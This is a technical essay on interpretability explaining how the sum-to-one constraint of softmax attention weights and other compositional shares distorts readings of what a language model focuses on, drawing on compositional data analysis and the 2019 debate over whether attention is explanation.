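# Why attention weights and other sum-to-one quantities mislead about what a model attends to

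## Attention weights, output probabilities and three meanings of focus

Attention weights are numbers inside a transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. They set how much each word in a text contributes when the network updates its representation of a given word, and for any one update they are positive and add up to one. To learn how a model arrived at an answer, researchers often draw the weights as a heat map over a text or an image and read the bright spots as what the model focused on. They read output probabilities, which also add up to one, as a record of what the model favours. The fixed total complicates both readings, because no number can grow unless another shrinks, so each depends on all the rest.

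### How an attention head works

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and represents each token by a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to them. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that carry information from one token position to another, and a large model has hundreds or thousands of them.

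Take a single head at position $i$. It multiplies the vector $x_i$ by a learned matrix to get a query, $q_i$, and multiplies the vector $x_j$ of every visible token by another learned matrix to get a key, $k_j$. The attention score for the pair is the dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of $d_k$, the number of entries in each:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

The softmax function then turns the scores into attention weights. It raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total:

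$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m} e^{s_{im}}}$$

Here, "attention score" always means the number before the softmax, though some papers use it for the number after. All the weights of one head for one query position form an attention row. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) compares the row to a budget of exactly one, which the head has to allocate in full whether or not any visible token is useful. The first token of every text is an extreme case. Models that generate one token at a time use a causal mask, which limits a query to its own position and earlier ones. The first token can therefore attend only to itself (Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues, 2026, *BOS Summary*), so its weight on itself is 1 whatever its score.

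The weights decide the proportions of a mixture, and the ingredients come from elsewhere. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, lay out the remaining steps. The head multiplies each $x_j$ by a matrix $W_V$ to get a value vector, adds up the value vectors in proportion to the attention weights, and multiplies the sum by an output matrix $W_O$. Since these operations are linear, it makes no difference if the projection comes before the sum:

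$$o_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\,u_j, \qquad u_j = W_O W_V x_j$$

The vector $u_j$ is the projected value vector of token $j$, which is what the head would add at position $i$ if token $j$ received all the attention. Elhage and colleagues stress that the computation has two separable parts: queries and keys determine which tokens the head takes information from, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what information it takes.

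A made-up example with three tokens shows the whole calculation. The text is "Paris is", preceded by the start marker that many models put before every input, and we calculate the head's output at "is". The projected value vectors have two entries each instead of the thousands in a real model.

| Token | Score | $e^{\text{score}}$ | Weight | Projected value vector | Weight × vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
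| start marker | 2.77 | 16 | 0.80 | (0.1, 0) | (0.08, 0) |
| Paris | 1.10 | 3 | 0.15 | (0, 4) | (0, 0.60) |
| is | 0.00 | 1 | 0.05 | (2, 0) | (0.10, 0) |

Dividing each exponential by their total, 20, gives the weights. The last column adds up to the head's output, (0.18, 0.60). The start marker has 80% of the attention, but most of the output comes from "Paris", which has 15%.

### What the softmax discards

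Suppose that every score in a row rises by the same constant $c$. Each exponential grows by the factor $e^c$, the total grows by the same factor, and the two cancel:

$$\frac{e^{s_{ij}+c}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}+c}} = \frac{e^c\, e^{s_{ij}}}{e^c \sum_m e^{s_{im}}} = a_{ij}$$

Adding 5 to the scores in the example makes them 7.77, 6.10 and 5.00, and the weights are still 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. This property is the softmax's shift invariance. It means that an attention row cannot distinguish a query that matched several keys strongly from one that matched all of them poorly but some a little less poorly than others. The row does fix the differences between scores, through the logarithms of ratios of weights:

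$$\log\frac{a_{ij}}{a_{im}} = s_{ij} - s_{im}$$

For the start marker and "Paris", the logarithm of 0.80/0.15 is 1.67, exactly the gap between 2.77 and 1.10.

Statisticians call the division of positive amounts by their total closure, and they call the result a composition: a set of positive parts with a fixed total, which carries only relative information. Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *Which Question Is Your Attention Metric Answering?*, treat attention rows in just this way. Closure also ties the parts together. If the start marker's score alone rises by 1.10, its exponential triples to 48, and the weight on "Paris" drops from 0.15 to about 0.06 although nothing about "Paris" or its score has changed. (Such ties can produce spurious correlations, associations between shares that come from the division alone.)

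The last step of a language model applies the same function to the vocabulary. The model multiplies the final vector at the last position by an unembedding matrix, which yields one score, or logit, for every token it could write next. With $z_v$ as the logit of vocabulary entry $v$, the softmax gives the probability

$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_w e^{z_w}}$$

and the model draws its next token from these probabilities. Shift invariance holds here too. A probability of 0.9 shows that one logit stands well above the rest, and leaves open how high any of them is. For two candidate words the difference between their logits fixes the odds: a gap of 2 makes one word about 7.4 times as probable as the other, however the remaining vocabulary scores. One thing does set the two uses apart. Nothing like a value vector follows the softmax over the vocabulary, so its probabilities are what the model delivers,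 whereas an attention weight is an intermediate quantity whose consequences depend on the vector it multiplies.

### Other shares that interpreters read

Because there are so many individual weights, researchers often add them up by group. Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, split an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. *Buried in Textual Debt* (2026) sums the weights on the image tokens, averages over heads, and uses the result to summarize how strongly the model attends to the image. *On the Limits of Token Reduction for Efficient Unified Vision Language Training* (2026) divides the total attention among the system prompt, image, instruction and output. Summing the weights on the tokens of a retrieved document likewise gives the share of attention on retrieved text.

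A group's share of attention depends on how many tokens it has, and an image can easily have more tokens than the question about it. Some authors therefore use the average weight per token. *Look on Demand* (2026) reports both figures for LLaVA-1.6-7B, an open vision-language model. Per token, text receives substantially more attention than the image. In total, the image dominates the early layers because it has more tokens, and text overtakes it only in later layers. The claim that the model "attends mostly to text" can therefore be true per token but false in total for the same layer.

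Closure also occurs outside attention. Mixture-of-experts models replace one large block of the network with many smaller ones, called experts, and use only a few for each token. Moonshot's Kimi K3 uses 16 of 896, according to Rizwan and colleagues. A router scores the experts, and in many designs it converts the scores into weights that sum to one. Saliency maps give each pixel or word a number for how sensitive the output is to it, often the size of a gradient, and software commonly rescales the map so that its entries sum to one. This rescaling is a simple division, without a softmax, and it removes the overall scale. Two inputs can therefore give the same rescaled map even if the output is barely sensitive to one and extremely sensitive to the other.

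### Allocation, contribution and effect

People use "focus" to mean at least three different things. Allocation is the weight a token receives, $a_{ij}$. Contribution is the vector the token adds to the output, $a_{ij}u_j$. Effect is how the model's behaviour changes when an experimenter alters the token, its weight or its vector.

An attention heat map shows allocation, but readers usually take it to show effect, that is, what the model relied on in reaching its answer. Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, observe that people widely read the map "as a record of where the model looks", and list methods that crop an image to its most-attended region or delete its least-attended tokens. These methods make sense only if low weight means low effect. Some papers move directly from one sense to another. *Sci-Rho* (2026), a benchmark of science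 problems in several languages, finds that the ratio of image attention is lowest for prompts in Chinese and concludes that the model relies less on the picture for those prompts. *Balancing Efficiency and Efficacy* (2026) takes a high ratio to mean that the model is "actively extracting visual information". *Why Multimodal In-Context Learning Lags Behind?* (2026) presents attention per token under the heading of token contributions. Any of these conclusions may be correct, but the attention figures alone do not establish them.

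Allocation and contribution differ most visibly at sink tokens. A sink token, usually the first token, receives a large share of attention whatever its content, and researchers still dispute why. In seven vision-language models that Zhang and colleagues measured, the main sink in the text received 40% to 65% of the attention from the question.

*Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (2026) reports both attention weights and value vector lengths for a model that controls a robot. In one early layer, the start marker received 0.78 of the attention, compared with 0.112 for the language tokens and 0.012 for the image tokens. But its value vector had a length of only 0.73, while the median was 6.19 for language tokens and 12.50 for image tokens. Multiplying weight by length gives roughly 0.57 for the start marker and 0.69 for the language tokens, so the start marker has the smaller product despite having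 about seven times the weight. The product is only a rough guide to each token's contribution, because the vectors of different tokens can cancel when the head adds them and the output matrix can stretch some more than others, but it shows that the ranking by weight can change once vector length is included.

Contribution does not determine effect either. A head adds its output to a running sum that many other heads also feed, and later layers may not use what it added, or may get the same information by another route. Measuring the effect requires changing something and observing the output. Zhang and colleagues did this with the image tokens that behave like sinks, editing their keys so that they no longer drew attention. In Qwen3-VL-8B, an open vision-language model, the edit reduced the largest share of within-image attention on any one token from 25% to 4%. The brightest spot on the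 attention map never fell on the object that the question was about before the edit, but did so for 47% of the images afterwards. Someone who trusted the maps would conclude that the model missed the object before the edit and often found it afterwards, yet the edited and unedited models gave the same answer in 99% of cases.

Conversely, similar attention shares can accompany very different effects. In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied driving models that receive camera images and a prompt, then write out reasoning before choosing a direction. They measured the shares of attention on the image, the prompt and the generated text, which sum to one by construction. They also measured how far the log-probability of the correct decision fell when they replaced the reasoning with padding. In a model whose training always put reasoning first, generated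 text received 47% of the attention, and the log-probability fell by 1.81. In a model trained on a mixture of orders, the corresponding figures were 46% and 0.31.

Lin and colleagues also trained a model to decide first and explain afterwards. It placed 30% of its attention on the image, compared with 18% for the model that reasons first, and 23% on generated text, compared with 47%. Blacking out the image lowered the log-probability of the correct decision by 1.27, compared with 0.25 for the model that reasons first, so allocation and effect both rose. But closure, the requirement that the shares sum to one, would produce much of the rise in allocation anyway. If the image and prompt had divided the freed attention in their old proportions, the image share would have reached about 26%, which accounts for about seven tenths of the observed rise. The experiment with the blacked-out image does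 not have this problem, because its result is not part of a fixed total.

What does a large share of a fixed total show about a model's focus, and in which of these senses? One answer is to trust the weights, because attention patterns are the only mechanism by which a transformer mixes information between tokens, as Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) note in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*. Another is to multiply each weight by its value vector before reading it, because a high weight on a short value vector adds little to the output, as the same paper notes. Papamichalis and Ruane would compare rows by the log-ratios of their parts, and treat the sink's share separately from how the other tokens divide the remainder. A fourth view is that the normalization itself produces some large weights. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews a widely discussed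 explanation that the sum-to-one rule forces a head to place its attention somewhere even when no token in view is relevant, so a large weight may reflect only the lack of a relevant token.

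## How a fixed total distorts the comparison of its parts

Dividing two unrelated quantities by the same third quantity makes the results correlate. The statistician Karl Pearson described this in 1897 as spurious correlation. His result is relevant to attention weights because they also share a divisor, the sum of exponentials in the softmax. A related problem that geologists encountered when comparing percentages is relevant too.

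### A common divisor makes unrelated quantities correlate

If $x$, $y$ and $z$ are independent quantities, the ratios $x/z$ and $y/z$ still rise and fall together, because both are small when $z$ is large and large when $z$ is small.

How strongly they do so depends on the coefficient of variation of each quantity, $v$, which is its standard deviation divided by its mean. If the variation is modest, the percentage by which $x/z$ departs from its average is roughly the percentage departure of $x$ minus that of $z$, and the same goes for $y/z$. The two differences have only $z$ in common, so their covariance is $v_z^2$. Dividing by their standard deviations gives Pearson's approximation:

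$$r \approx \frac{v_z^2}{\sqrt{(v_x^2+v_z^2)(v_y^2+v_z^2)}}$$

If all three coefficients are equal, this comes to $v^2/2v^2$, or 0.5. The textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* gives an example with three bones of the human skeleton. If someone groups measurements of these bones in threes at random, ignoring which person each came from, the ratios of two of the bones to the third will still have a correlation of probably about 0.5. An exercise in the same textbook uses Pearson's own data, in which the coefficients of variation for the breadth, height and length of certain skulls are 3.89%, 3.50% and 3.24%. With these values, the formula gives a correlation of 0.43 between breadth/length and height/length from the shared divisor alone.

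Suppose a researcher records the weight one head places on a name and on a verb over thousands of prompts, and the start marker supplies most of the softmax's denominator. The start marker then plays the part of $z$. The logarithm of each weight is close to that token's score minus the start marker's score. If all three scores are independent and have the same variance, the two logarithms have a correlation of about 0.5. The researcher might conclude that the head attends to names and verbs together, even though the correlation comes only from the start marker's score.

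### The constant-sum problem

In a composition the divisor is the total of the parts, and every part belongs to that total. This pushes correlations downwards. According to Aitchison, in *Compositional Data Analysis*, it was the geologist Felix Chayes who, from about 1960, led the criticism of colleagues who applied ordinary correlation to the components of rocks. Chayes called attention to a negative bias that spoiled any sensible interpretation. (Aitchison, a statistician who later developed the log-ratio methods for such data, adds that "the same silly and meaningless analysis persisted" regardless.)

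The bias follows from a short derivation. Let $a_1, \dots, a_D$ be the parts of a composition. Their sum is 1 in every observation, and a constant has zero covariance with anything, so

$$0 = \mathrm{Cov}\Big(a_i, \sum_{j} a_j\Big) = \mathrm{Var}(a_i) + \sum_{j \neq i} \mathrm{Cov}(a_i, a_j)$$

and therefore

$$\sum_{j \neq i} \mathrm{Cov}(a_i, a_j) = -\mathrm{Var}(a_i)$$

Any part that varies at all must have a negative covariance with at least one other part. If the $D$ parts are exchangeable, meaning that they all behave alike statistically, the negative total divides evenly among the other $D-1$ parts and each pair has the correlation

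$$r = -\frac{1}{D-1}$$

When shares come from unrelated and similar amounts, the expected correlation between any two of them is −1 for two parts, −0.5 for three and −0.1 for eleven. Zero is therefore the wrong benchmark for "no relationship". If two of three such shares had a correlation of 0, that would suggest a positive association between the underlying amounts.

The fixed total matters in language models because the tokens in an attention row are far from exchangeable. If a thousand tokens were exchangeable, the expected correlation between any two of their shares would be only −0.001. But a sink token can hold half the row or more, and if its share varies from prompt to prompt, its covariances with all the other tokens must add up to minus the variance of its share. The correlation between the sink's share and the combined share of everything else is exactly −1 in any model, trained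 or untrained. The same holds when researchers divide attention into two groups, such as image and text, so a graph in which text attention rises as image attention falls shows the same change twice.

Both distortions can occur in the same row. The weights of two ordinary tokens can correlate positively with each other, because both are divided by the same total, which comes mostly from the sink, while each correlates negatively with the sink's weight.

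### What happens when one score changes

A softmax over three tokens shows the mechanism. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give the weights in the first row of this table.

| Change | Scores | Weights | Second weight ÷ third |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 1, 0 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 2.72 |
| First score rises by 1 | 3, 1, 0 | 0.844, 0.114, 0.042 | 2.72 |
| Second and third scores fall by 1 | 2, 0, −1 | 0.844, 0.114, 0.042 | 2.72 |

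When the first score rises from 2 to 3, the second token loses more than half its weight although its score has not moved. The third token loses the same proportion, 53%, so the ratio between the two stays at 2.72, which is $e^1$, the exponential of the difference between their scores. The derivative of the softmax shows that this is general. For a small change in score $i$, the weight on any other token $j$ changes at the rate

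$$\frac{\partial a_j}{\partial s_i} = -a_i a_j$$

so each of the others loses the fraction $a_i$ of its weight per unit of score. A token that already has a large weight therefore does the most to the rest of the row when its score moves. With a weight of 0.80, a small rise of 0.01 in its score takes about 0.8% from every other token, whereas the same rise for a token with a weight of 0.05 takes about 0.05%.

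The last two rows of the table have identical weights. The weights alone don't show whether the first token became a better match for the query or the other two became worse ones. Aitchison illustrates this with a planter of water, soil and seed. In the evening a sample is 3/6 water, 2/6 soil and 1/6 seed, and by morning it is 6/9, 2/9 and 1/9. Rain could have raised the water from 18 to 36 kilos and left the 12 kilos of soil and 6 kilos of seed unchanged. Wind could also have blown away half the soil and half the seed and left the water at 18 kilos. A combination of rain and wind would fit too. Only evidence from outside the composition, such as an empty rain gauge, can show which happened.

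Many laboratory methods in biology measure only the share of each kind of messenger RNA (mRNA), the molecule that carries a gene's instructions, in the total. *Proportionality* (Lovell, Pawlowsky-Glahn and colleagues, 2015) used data from an experiment that counted the copies per cell, so the shares could be compared with absolute amounts. The experiment followed 3,031 kinds of mRNA in yeast at 16 time points after the cells lost a key nutrient, which greatly changed the total amount of mRNA. Between the start and the third hour, 1,399 of the mRNAs became less abundant in absolute terms while their shares rose. A biologist with only the shares could easily have reported that nearly half the genes had become more active, when the cells were making fewer copies of their mRNAs. Shares can also distort correlations. For one pair of mRNAs, the copy numbers had a strong positive correlation over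 time, while the shares had almost the opposite correlation.

Attention differs from the planter and the yeast in two respects. First, researchers with access to a model do have a gauge, because they can read its scores directly. Second, closure in a softmax is a step in the computation, whereas in the laboratory it is a limitation of the measurement. When the second token's weight in the table falls from 0.245 to 0.114, the head adds less than half as much of that token's vector to its output. It is therefore correct to say that the token now gets a smaller share, but a mistake to conclude from this that the token has become less relevant to the query or that something about the token has changed.

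### Why weights shrink as the context grows

Adding tokens to a prompt has the same effect as raising a competitor's score, since each new token adds a positive amount to the denominator. Suppose one token scores 4 above all the others and the others are equal. Among $n$ tokens its weight is

$$a = \frac{e^4}{e^4 + (n-1)}$$

| Tokens in the row | Weight on the high-scoring token | Score gap needed for a weight of one half | Entropy as a share of its maximum |
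|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.36 | 4.6 | 78% |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 6.9 | 98% |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 9.2 | 99.8% |

The query matches the token equally well in all three rows. On the same color scale, a heat map of the shortest prompt would show a bright spot, and one of the longest would look almost blank. To keep the same weight, the token's score would have to exceed the other tokens' scores by a margin that grows with the logarithm of the number of tokens, a condition that *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) states as a lemma.

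A fixed total makes it hard to compare attention across prompts of different lengths. A weight of 0.02 is twice the average among 100 tokens and two hundred times the average among 10,000. The problem also arises within a single response, because the context grows with every token the model writes. *LaPA$^2$* (2025), a method for steering long texts, defines attention dilution as the steady fall in the total weight on a prefix of fixed length as the sequence gets longer. If scores have the same distribution at every position, the prefix's expected share is its length divided by the length of the whole sequence. The expected share of a 50-token instruction would fall from 50% to 5% as the sequence grew from 100 tokens to 1,000. Attention to the instruction should therefore fall even if the model has not begun to ignore it, and only a steeper fall would be evidence that it has.

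A sink that takes half of an attention row halves every other weight, whether the row has four thousand tokens or one million. Rizwan and colleagues argue that the sink does more harm at one million, because each useful token already has so little weight. But a sink can keep half of a growing row only if its lead in score also grows, so a constant share reflects a change in the scores.

The more a model's scores can differ, the less its attention has to be diluted at a given length. Mudarisov, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of Normalization in Attention Mechanism*, prove that if all scores lie between fixed limits, every weight in a row of $L$ tokens lies between $C_1/L$ and $C_2/L$, where neither constant depends on $L$. This applies to softmax and any similar rule that doesn't adjust for length. But the constants can be enormous. If scores may range from −10 to 10, $C_2$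 is $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, and one token could still hold 99.8% of the attention among a million. The proof guarantees dilution once the row is long enough, but measurements are needed to show whether it occurs in a given model at the lengths people use.

Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) provide such measurements in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* and separate the effect of the fixed total from other causes. They trained a small language model to read a whole collection of documents and name the one that answers a question. They then examined six attention heads in one layer that carry the information about which document is relevant. As the collection grew from 500 documents to 10,000, the attention on the right document fell from 0.82 to 0.002, and the share of questions for which the model named the right document fell from 95.8% to 0.2%.

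Gollapudi and colleagues split up the fall using log-odds, the logarithm of the right document's attention divided by the attention on everything else. The log-odds dropped by 7.94. A collection 20 times as large would by itself account for log 20, or 3.00, of that drop. The other 4.94 came from a fall in the right document's scores relative to those of its competitors. Size alone would have lowered the right document's attention weight from 0.82 to about 0.19, far above the actual 0.002.

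Most of the drop therefore came from the query matching the right document less well, which dilution alone would not explain. The document's highest score fell from 25.3 to 13.9. Documents in this model cannot attend to one another, so a document's keys hardly depend on what else is in the collection. The change must have come mainly from the query, which absorbs information from the whole collection in earlier layers. Tougher competition may also have contributed to the drop. The smaller collections consist mostly of the right answers to other questions, and many of the wrong documents that nearly match a given question are added only as the collection grows.

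Their measurements also show that, because the weights must sum to one, content from the wrong documents replaced content from the right document in the layer's output as the right document lost its share. The output's length shrank by only about 36%, while the part that came from the right document fell from 0.91 of that length to 0.01. Dilution in this model therefore changed the output itself, as well as the displayed weights.

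The right document could still rank first when its share of the attention was low. At 2,500 documents it received only about 10% of the attention in the six heads, yet for 51% of the questions at least one of the layer's 16 heads gave it the highest score. This test is lenient because any one head is enough, but a random ranking would almost never pass it. When Gollapudi and colleagues trained a version that multiplies the scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of documents, accuracy at 10,000 documents rose from 0.2% to more than 16%. Even then, the right document received less than 2% of the attention in the six heads.

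### Entropy and the length of the context

Researchers often summarize a whole attention row by its entropy:

$$H = -\sum_j a_j \log a_j$$

Entropy is 0 if one token has all the attention and reaches its maximum, $\log n$, if all $n$ tokens have equal weights. People read low entropy as sharp focus and high entropy as diffuse focus. Because the maximum depends on $n$, entropy needs a correction for length, but dividing by $\log n$, the obvious choice, is not enough. In the last column of the table above, the corrected figure climbs from 78% to 99.8% as $n$ grows, although the high-scoring token's score stays 4 above the others.

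Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures*, tested the effect of length on models they had trained on contexts of about 8,000 tokens. They lengthened the passages by adding only earlier text, so the last 8,000 tokens and the queries at the end stayed the same. In a model with ordinary full attention, mean attention entropy rose from 4.44 at 8,000 tokens to 7.07 at 64,000, which is equivalent to going from an even spread over 85 tokens to one over about 1,180.

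Part of this rise is again arithmetic. If the model had divided its attention equally among eight blocks of 8,000 tokens, and had been as selective within each block as it was within the original one, entropy would have risen by log 8, or 2.08. It actually rose by 2.63, so attention within the blocks was also less concentrated, on average, than over the original 8,000 tokens. Hu and colleagues then multiplied the queries by a factor that grows slowly with position, which widens the gaps between scores. This cut the change in entropy by about half and largely restored the model's ability to find planted facts at 32,000 tokens, so the flattening contributed to the failure in this model.

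Stable entropy does not guarantee that a model finds the information it needs. Two of the models that Hu and colleagues compared use sparse attention, in which each query selects a fixed number of blocks of text, and this limits how far attention can spread. Between 8,000 and 64,000 tokens, entropy changed by an average of 0.20 in one, called HiLS, and 0.31 in the other, Native Sparse Attention. At 64,000 tokens, HiLS ranked the block with the needed fact first in at least one layer in 98% of cases, compared with 10% for Native Sparse Attention. At 128,000 tokens, their accuracy on the same task was 100% and 9%, respectively. Entropy measures how concentrated the weights are, not which tokens have them. Mudarisov and colleagues recommend monitoring entropy for early signs that a head can no longer tell tokens apart. A rise may be a useful warning, but stable entropy is only weak evidence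 that the head can still do so.

### What happens when someone drops a part

Because the sink takes up so much of a row, an analyst might delete it and rescale the remaining weights to sum to one. Statisticians call the result a subcomposition. This rescaling can change correlations and reverse comparisons between samples.

Greenacre and Primicerio (2013), in *Compositional Data and Log-ratio Analysis*, show this with the shares of four fatty acids in six biological samples. They calculate the correlations among all four, then remove one, 18:0, rescale the other three and calculate again. The correlation between 16:1 and 18:4 changes from −0.671 to −0.952, and the correlation between 20:5 and 18:4 changes from 0.357 to −0.139. Two researchers studying the same samples, one including 18:0 and one omitting it, could therefore reach opposite conclusions about how 20:5 and 18:4 are related.

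Their data also contain a reversal of ranks. The table lists the share of 20:5 in each sample before and after the deletion.

| Sample | Share of 18:0 | Share of 20:5 among four acids | Share of 20:5 among three acids |
|---|---|---|---|
| B7 | 0.515 | 0.196 | 0.403 |
| B6 | 0.387 | 0.217 | 0.353 |
| H6 | 0.059 | 0.221 | 0.235 |
| H5 | 0.050 | 0.351 | 0.369 |
| D5 | 0.040 | 0.228 | 0.237 |
| D4 | 0.025 | 0.294 | 0.302 |

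Sample B7 has the lowest share of 20:5 of any sample when the total includes all four acids, but the highest when 18:0 is removed. Over half of B7 was 18:0, so removing it roughly doubles B7's other shares, whereas D4 had hardly any 18:0 and its shares barely change. Within each sample, the ratios between the remaining acids stay the same, and so does their order.

An attention row with a sink behaves the same way. In a hypothetical prompt A, the start marker (the sink) gets 0.80 of the attention, a name gets 0.10 and the other tokens share 0.10. In prompt B, the figures are 0.40, 0.20 and 0.40. With the start marker included, the head attends to the name twice as much in B. Deleting the start marker and rescaling gives the name 0.50 in A and 0.33 in B, which reverses the comparison. Both results are correct, but the first uses the name's share of all the attention and the second uses its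 share of the attention that did not go to the sink. A claim that the head "attends more to the name in B" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies which share is being compared.

An analysis has subcompositional coherence if it gives the same answer with or without the extra parts. Aitchison treats this as one of the two main principles for analyzing compositions, the other being that only relative values matter. Correlation does not have this property. When Lovell and colleagues removed just the ten most abundant of 3,031 yeast mRNAs and recalculated the shares, correlations among the remaining ones changed. Ratios between parts do have the property, which is the starting point for comparing attention rows by log-ratios.

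### When a fixed total does no harm

Closure preserves some comparisons. Within a single attention row, the weights have the same order as the scores, and the ratio of two weights depends only on their two scores. If a head gives one word 0.12 and another 0.03 for the same query, the first matched that query better, regardless of how much weight the sink took. Most of the problems described above come from comparing the weights themselves across rows, whether those rows come from different prompts, heads, layers or models.

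Closure is also harmless when the question is about shares. An engineer may want to know what fraction of a head's weight falls on the start marker, or outside the last thousand tokens, and can read this directly from the weights. A change in that fraction needs no correction, as long as nobody takes it as proof that a particular token gained or lost relevance.

A stable total also removes most of the difficulty. Lovell and colleagues explain that if cells contain the same total amount of mRNA under all conditions, each mRNA's share is proportional to its actual amount. If a share doubles, so does the amount, and correlations between shares match those between amounts. Negative correlations may remain, but they reflect the amounts themselves, since one can rise only if others fall. Lovell and colleagues warn that biologists commonly assumed a constant total without checking.

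If the total varies but someone has recorded it, multiplying each share by its total recovers the amounts. This works less well for attention than for yeast, because attention scores lack the natural zero that a count of mRNA molecules has. The denominator of the softmax is easy to record, and multiplying by it gives back the exponentials of the scores. But the softmax is shift-invariant, meaning that adding the same constant to every score leaves the weights unchanged, so a large exponential need not mean a strong match in any sense that affects the model.

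Experimenters can instead compare two prompts of equal length that differ in one word, and check that the differences between the scores of the unchanged tokens, including the sink, are the same in both. If they are, a higher weight on the changed word means that its score rose relative to the others. The check is necessary because changing a word can alter the representations of every later token, including the one that supplies the query, and so shift scores throughout the row.

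## The case for reading attention weights as evidence of focus

The simplest way to judge what a model focuses on is to read its attention weights directly. Defenders of this approach accept that the weights in a row depend on one another, but point out that the model uses them to produce its output. In 2019, three research teams debated whether this makes the weights an explanation, based on experiments with text classifiers of a kind that language models have since replaced. More recently, researchers have used attention weights to predict which passages an answer depends on and which parts of the answer lack support. These predictions can be accurate when a fitted model determines how much each head counts.

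### Weights as part of the computation

Attention weights are harder to dismiss as evidence of focus than a model's written reasons for an answer, which may have little to do with how the model reached it. An attention head uses its weights to calculate its output, so changing the weights would usually change the output, though different sets of weights can give the same output if the value vectors are similar enough.

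Attention is also the only way information passes between positions in a transformer. If every head in every layer gave a token a weight of zero, nothing the model computed at other positions could depend on that token. This makes small weights informative. A head that gives a token a weight of 0.001 adds only a thousandth of the token's projected value vector, which is negligible unless the vector is extremely long. But another head may read the same token, and an earlier layer may already have copied its content to another position, so a small weight in one head rules out only a direct contribution through that head.

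The defence is most convincing for heads with a recognizable function. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025), Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry gave Phi-3.5-mini, a small open language model, a report of an American football game and asked for the length of a kicker's shortest field goal. While the model wrote a sentence listing his three field goals as 27, 21 and 25 yards, head 4 in layer 19 put high weights on those numbers in the report. Two other heads put high weights on seemingly unrelated words.

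Researchers have found many heads of the first kind. Retrieval heads copy information from the context. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to whatever followed it, which lets a model continue a repeated sequence. Clark and colleagues found heads with different specialties in BERT, an older language model that processes text in both directions. Some of them follow grammatical links, such as the one between a verb and its object. In heads like these, the weights are a reasonable guide to which tokens the head is using. A heat map that averages over all heads mixes them with many others whose weights can't be interpreted this way.

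### The 2019 exchange

Jain and Wallace (2019) began the debate with *Attention is not Explanation*. They trained networks on ten English datasets, including film reviews, news articles and hospital discharge summaries. Most of their results are for a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads text in both directions and produces a vector for each word. A single attention layer then takes a weighted average of the vectors, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction. They reasoned that if attention explained the prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and moving the attention to other words should change the output.

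They first compared attention with gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each word, and with the change in output after deleting a word. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair. It is 1 if the rankings agree on every pair and 0 if they agree on half. For IMDb film reviews, tau between attention and gradients averaged 0.37, so the two ordered about 68% of word pairs the same way. When the task was to tell baseball posts from hockey posts, the averages for the two classes were only 0.08 and 0.13.

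Tau counts every pair of words equally, which is a drawback here. An average IMDb review has 179 words and therefore 15,931 pairs, and only 880 of them involve any of the five words with the most attention. The rest compare words that may all have tiny weights. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) argues that the noise from such pairs often makes the correlations misleading. Jain and Wallace acknowledged the problem but doubted that it explained their result, because gradients and deletions agreed with each other much better than either agreed with attention. They also tested a simpler network in which each word's vector depended on that word alone. With the same measure and reviews, tau rose to about 0.65.

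Next, they changed the attention weights of trained networks and kept everything else fixed. They shuffled each text's weights among its words 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. The change was often small, even when one word had originally held most of the attention. They also searched for adversarial attention, meaning weights as different as possible from the originals that moved the predicted probabilities by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). For one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the adversarial weights highlighted "was", but the predicted probability of a positive review was 0.01 with both. They found such weights for many texts. The main exception was discharge summaries of patients with diabetes, where a few telltale words determined the prediction and moving attention away from them changed it.

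In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested whether attention weights rank the inputs to the attention layer by importance. They set selected weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one and checked whether the classifier's decision changed. Zeroing the highest weight usually had more effect than zeroing a random one, but in the vast majority of cases it did not change the decision.

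They then erased weights one at a time until the decision changed, either from the highest attention downwards or in order of the gradient with respect to each weight. A better ranking should need fewer erasures. In 10 of 16 models, the gradient order needed fewer for more than half of the test texts. In all 16, it needed fewer on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order did. The exception was again a network without context, in which nothing mixed the words before the attention layer. There, attention did about as well as gradients or better.

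Because the weights must sum to one, these erasures also increase the weights of the remaining words. If a word holds half of the attention, removing it and rescaling doubles the weight of every other word. The test therefore measures the combined effect of removing the word and amplifying the rest. Serrano and Smith had a good reason to rescale, since the average vector would otherwise have shrunk in a way that never occurred in training. But if the rest of a review supports the same decision, doubling its weight could preserve that decision even if the erased word had contributed a great deal.

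In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied to Jain and Wallace, accepting their correlation results but objecting to their adversarial ones. They argued that a trained network computes its attention weights with parameters learned jointly with the rest of the model, so no actual model would produce weights that an experimenter picks separately for each text. They also argued that an explanation need not be the only one, and that a binary classifier averaging 179 words can produce the same output in many ways.

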